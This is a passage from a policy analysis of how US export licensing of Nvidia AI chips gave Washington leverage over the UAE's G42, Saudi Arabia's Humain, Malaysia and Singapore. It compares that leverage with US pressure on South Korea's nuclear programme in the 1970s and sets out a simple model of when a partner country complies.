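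BIS gave several reasons for the change in the UAE's status, including the country's export controls, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and Emirati help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the chips as a reward for that help. This is weaker evidence that the prospect of chips led the UAE to help, because the UAE had long opposed Iran for its own reasons and received the new status afterwards.

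The American companies' approvals have no end date, but those of G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027. If the two have not become American companies by then, they must apply again. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment.

G42's licence-free supply has an expiry date, so US officials can end it by doing nothing, whereas cutting off South Korea's reactor fuel in 1975 would have meant breaking a contract. Nvidia would also have to lobby for a renewal instead of against a cut. The expiry date therefore raises p, the chance of a cutoff if the partner refuses. But it also raises q, the chance of a cutoff after compliance, because G42 has to ask again even if it has done everything Washington wanted.

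TNW overstates the protection American ownership would give when it argues that such ownership is attractive because it would turn a licence into a property right. BIS can rewrite the rule without notice, and approved companies must still obey its controls on end uses and end users. Majority American ownership would also give Washington direct legal authority over the UAE's leading AI company, which Emirati leaders might regret in a later dispute.

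The campus has been slow to open. Satellite images from November 2025 showed its first two buildings partly complete, and Epoch AI, a research group, projected that they would be operating in December 2026. In late October the first 200 megawatts were still due that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives a higher figure, 500 megawatts. Iran has threatened to attack the site, but Nvidia's plans for the region "have not changed", according to Combs's *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (2026).

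### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, in May 2025, and Nvidia and AMD announced large deals with it within days. Washington wanted much the same from Humain as from G42. Humain said it would not buy Huawei equipment. This was easier for Humain than it had been for G42, because the new company had no Huawei equipment to remove.

Humain received its licence in November 2025, on the same day as G42 and for the same amount, 35,000 GB300 equivalents. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was visiting Washington that week and raised Saudi Arabia's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. Nvidia gained an approved buyer, and Elon Musk's xAI announced it would use a large data centre Humain planned to build.

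The two rivals had different building plans, so the identical totals suggest that diplomatic balance between them affected the decision. The July 2026 rule broke that balance by improving only the UAE's status. Saudi Arabia can see what the UAE did to earn the new status, but some of it, such as the UAE's part in the Iran war, would be hard for another partner to copy.

### Malaysia promises to follow American controls

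In July 2025, after repeated American complaints about diversion, Malaysia began to require a permit to export or tranship American AI chips. It made its main commitment in October, when it signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States. Malaysia agreed to align itself with American export controls and to keep its companies from supplying goods that those controls stopped others from selling. The United States set its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19 per cent and exempted some products.

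The agreement did not guarantee Malaysia any chips. Washington's leverage came mainly from the American consumer market, which fits Solingen's argument that trade-dependent governments avoid conduct that might jeopardise their market access. Washington also does not need Nvidia's cooperation to impose a tariff, because customs officers collect it at American ports. In February 2026, however, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them.

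Thirteen months after Malaysia signed its agreement, the United States put it among the five countries that need licences under the November 2026 rule. Although Malaysia had also changed its rules, its own companies lost licence-free access. American officials can reasonably say that a promise to control exports is not the same as stopping smugglers, but another government considering a similar promise has reason to assume a high q.

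Malaysia was already considering a law on data centres when the rule came out. Defending Singapore's record, a government spokesperson called it a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Singapore was also reviewing the rule and discussing the details with American officials (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers*, 2026).

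Neither Singapore nor Malaysia clearly made a concession in response to the rule. Singapore stated a position it already held, and Malaysia made its proposal before the rule. There is less evidence about Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and the rule was little more than two weeks old in early December. One option for these countries is to get named companies approved, as the UAE did, but none of the five could easily match the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has promised to invest in the United States over a decade.

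### The Gulf and South Korea compared

| | South Korea, 1975–76 | UAE, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Cancel a reprocessing plant, and with it a route to a bomb | Remove Huawei equipment, accept monitoring, invest in the United States |
| Other suppliers | France and Canada for reactors | Huawei, with few chips to spare; other American chipmakers, also under US licensing |
| Speed | About five months, after two refusals | About four months from G42's pledge on Chinese hardware to the Microsoft deal; later demands are still open |
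| Penalty for refusing | Loss of a $249 million credit, and perhaps of wider American support | No licences, and perhaps blacklisting |
| Reward for complying | Further nuclear cooperation | Far more advanced chips than the UAE had ever had |

Washington demanded much more of South Korea. President Park wanted the option to build nuclear weapons because he feared losing American protection, which no reactor loan could replace. G42 only had to swap Huawei's equipment for better American equipment that it wanted anyway. The UAE's faster compliance therefore does not show that chips give Washington more leverage than nuclear fuel did. A fair test would need a demand that threatened the UAE's security or its rulers' hold on power.

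The UAE has also faced a demand like the one made of South Korea. In its 2009 agreement for cooperation with the United States, it gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory, a promise so unusual that American officials called the agreement the "gold standard". The UAE had no such plants to close and wanted help to build its first reactors, which fits Miller's argument that dependence has the most effect before a programme starts. The agreement also shows that, long before G42 asked for chips, the UAE was willing to give up a sensitive technology in exchange for a supply it wanted.

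Offers of chips seem to have influenced the UAE more than threats did. Washington never publicly threatened to remove chips that G42 already had. It kept refusing or delaying new ones, then approved them in stages. The UAE began with few advanced chips, so each approval left it better off than before, though a buyer may experience a refused licence as a punishment.

The first section's model leaves out rewards. Let B be the value of anything extra that the partner gets only if it complies. Complying is then the better choice when

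(p − q) × D + B > V

In the earlier example, the partner refused because company lobbying had cut the value of the threat to 25, less than the 30 at which it valued its policy. If Washington also offers chips worth 10, the threat and the offer together are worth 35, and the partner complies. If the partner sees only an even chance of getting the chips, the offer is worth 5 and the total is 30, which gives it no reason to comply. The six months between the campus announcement and G42's licence probably reduced the value of Washington's next offer by making delivery seem less certain.

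Companies' wish to sell makes a US threat to cut off a partner's chips less believable, but it also makes a US offer more valuable, because Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle bring chips, capital and customers that the government does not have. The offer gives the US leverage only if a partner that refuses it cannot get the same things. That depends on export licensing, which the government still controls.

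Washington offered South Korea rewards too, but would not discuss the details until Seoul agreed to cancel the plant. With the UAE, officials announced the reward first and then spent the next year arguing over the conditions.

### A longer reach, or a sales deal?

Some accounts credit companies with extending American control. An export licence covers particular goods, while Microsoft's agreement with G42 covers how G42 protects data, guards its buildings and checks its customers. Microsoft staff can also observe a customer's cloud systems every day, which BIS officers cannot do. Because the agreement is a binding contract, it did not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule, which Washington dropped a year after the agreement.

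This arrangement makes a company with money at stake responsible for supervision. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including its stake in G42. While Smith sat on G42's board, he argued publicly that G42 should get its own chip licences, as Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reports. Washington was getting its assurances about G42 partly from a shareholder that wanted G42 to grow, though Smith may have been right that G42 had earned the licences.

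The opposing view is that Washington changed its demands because it wanted to sell chips. In January 2025 the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called for strict limits on partners' business with entities linked to the party (*Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines*, 2025). Four months later the main news from Abu Dhabi was the size of the campus and the accompanying investment. When Washington eased the rules in July 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) pointed to new revenue for American technology companies.

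Democrats suspect that private interests besides those of the chip companies influenced the licences. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture, shortly before Trump returned to office. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee describes the sheikh's links to that business and American intelligence agencies' concerns about G42. Nobody has shown that the purchase affected the licences. Helberg told Congress that the United States wants to export AI chips, so the suspicion wrongly assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had.

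Helberg's answer is plausible, but it implies that Washington's threat to withhold chips is weak. A partner can doubt that Washington will refuse a sale it wants for its own reasons.

Washington kept asking for restraint after the campus deal, and the monitoring system and the April 2027 deadline both came later. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, maintains that the July change will strengthen security. His company benefits from the change, but the monitoring is a real concession that few governments would welcome on their own soil.

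On balance, the sales view explains more of what happened after May 2025. The companies' reach helped Washington control how G42 uses American chips, which helps keep them from China. There is much less evidence that this reach changed Emirati policy on anything else. The UAE's largest other concession was investment, which a wealthy state looking for returns might have made anyway.

The April 2027 deadline will be the hardest test yet of Washington's threat. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco are all partners in Stargate UAE, so if G42's access lapses, these four American companies could be hurt as well as G42. If G42 stays in Emirati hands and BIS renews its approval anyway, other partner countries will have reason to expect Washington to back down over their chips too.
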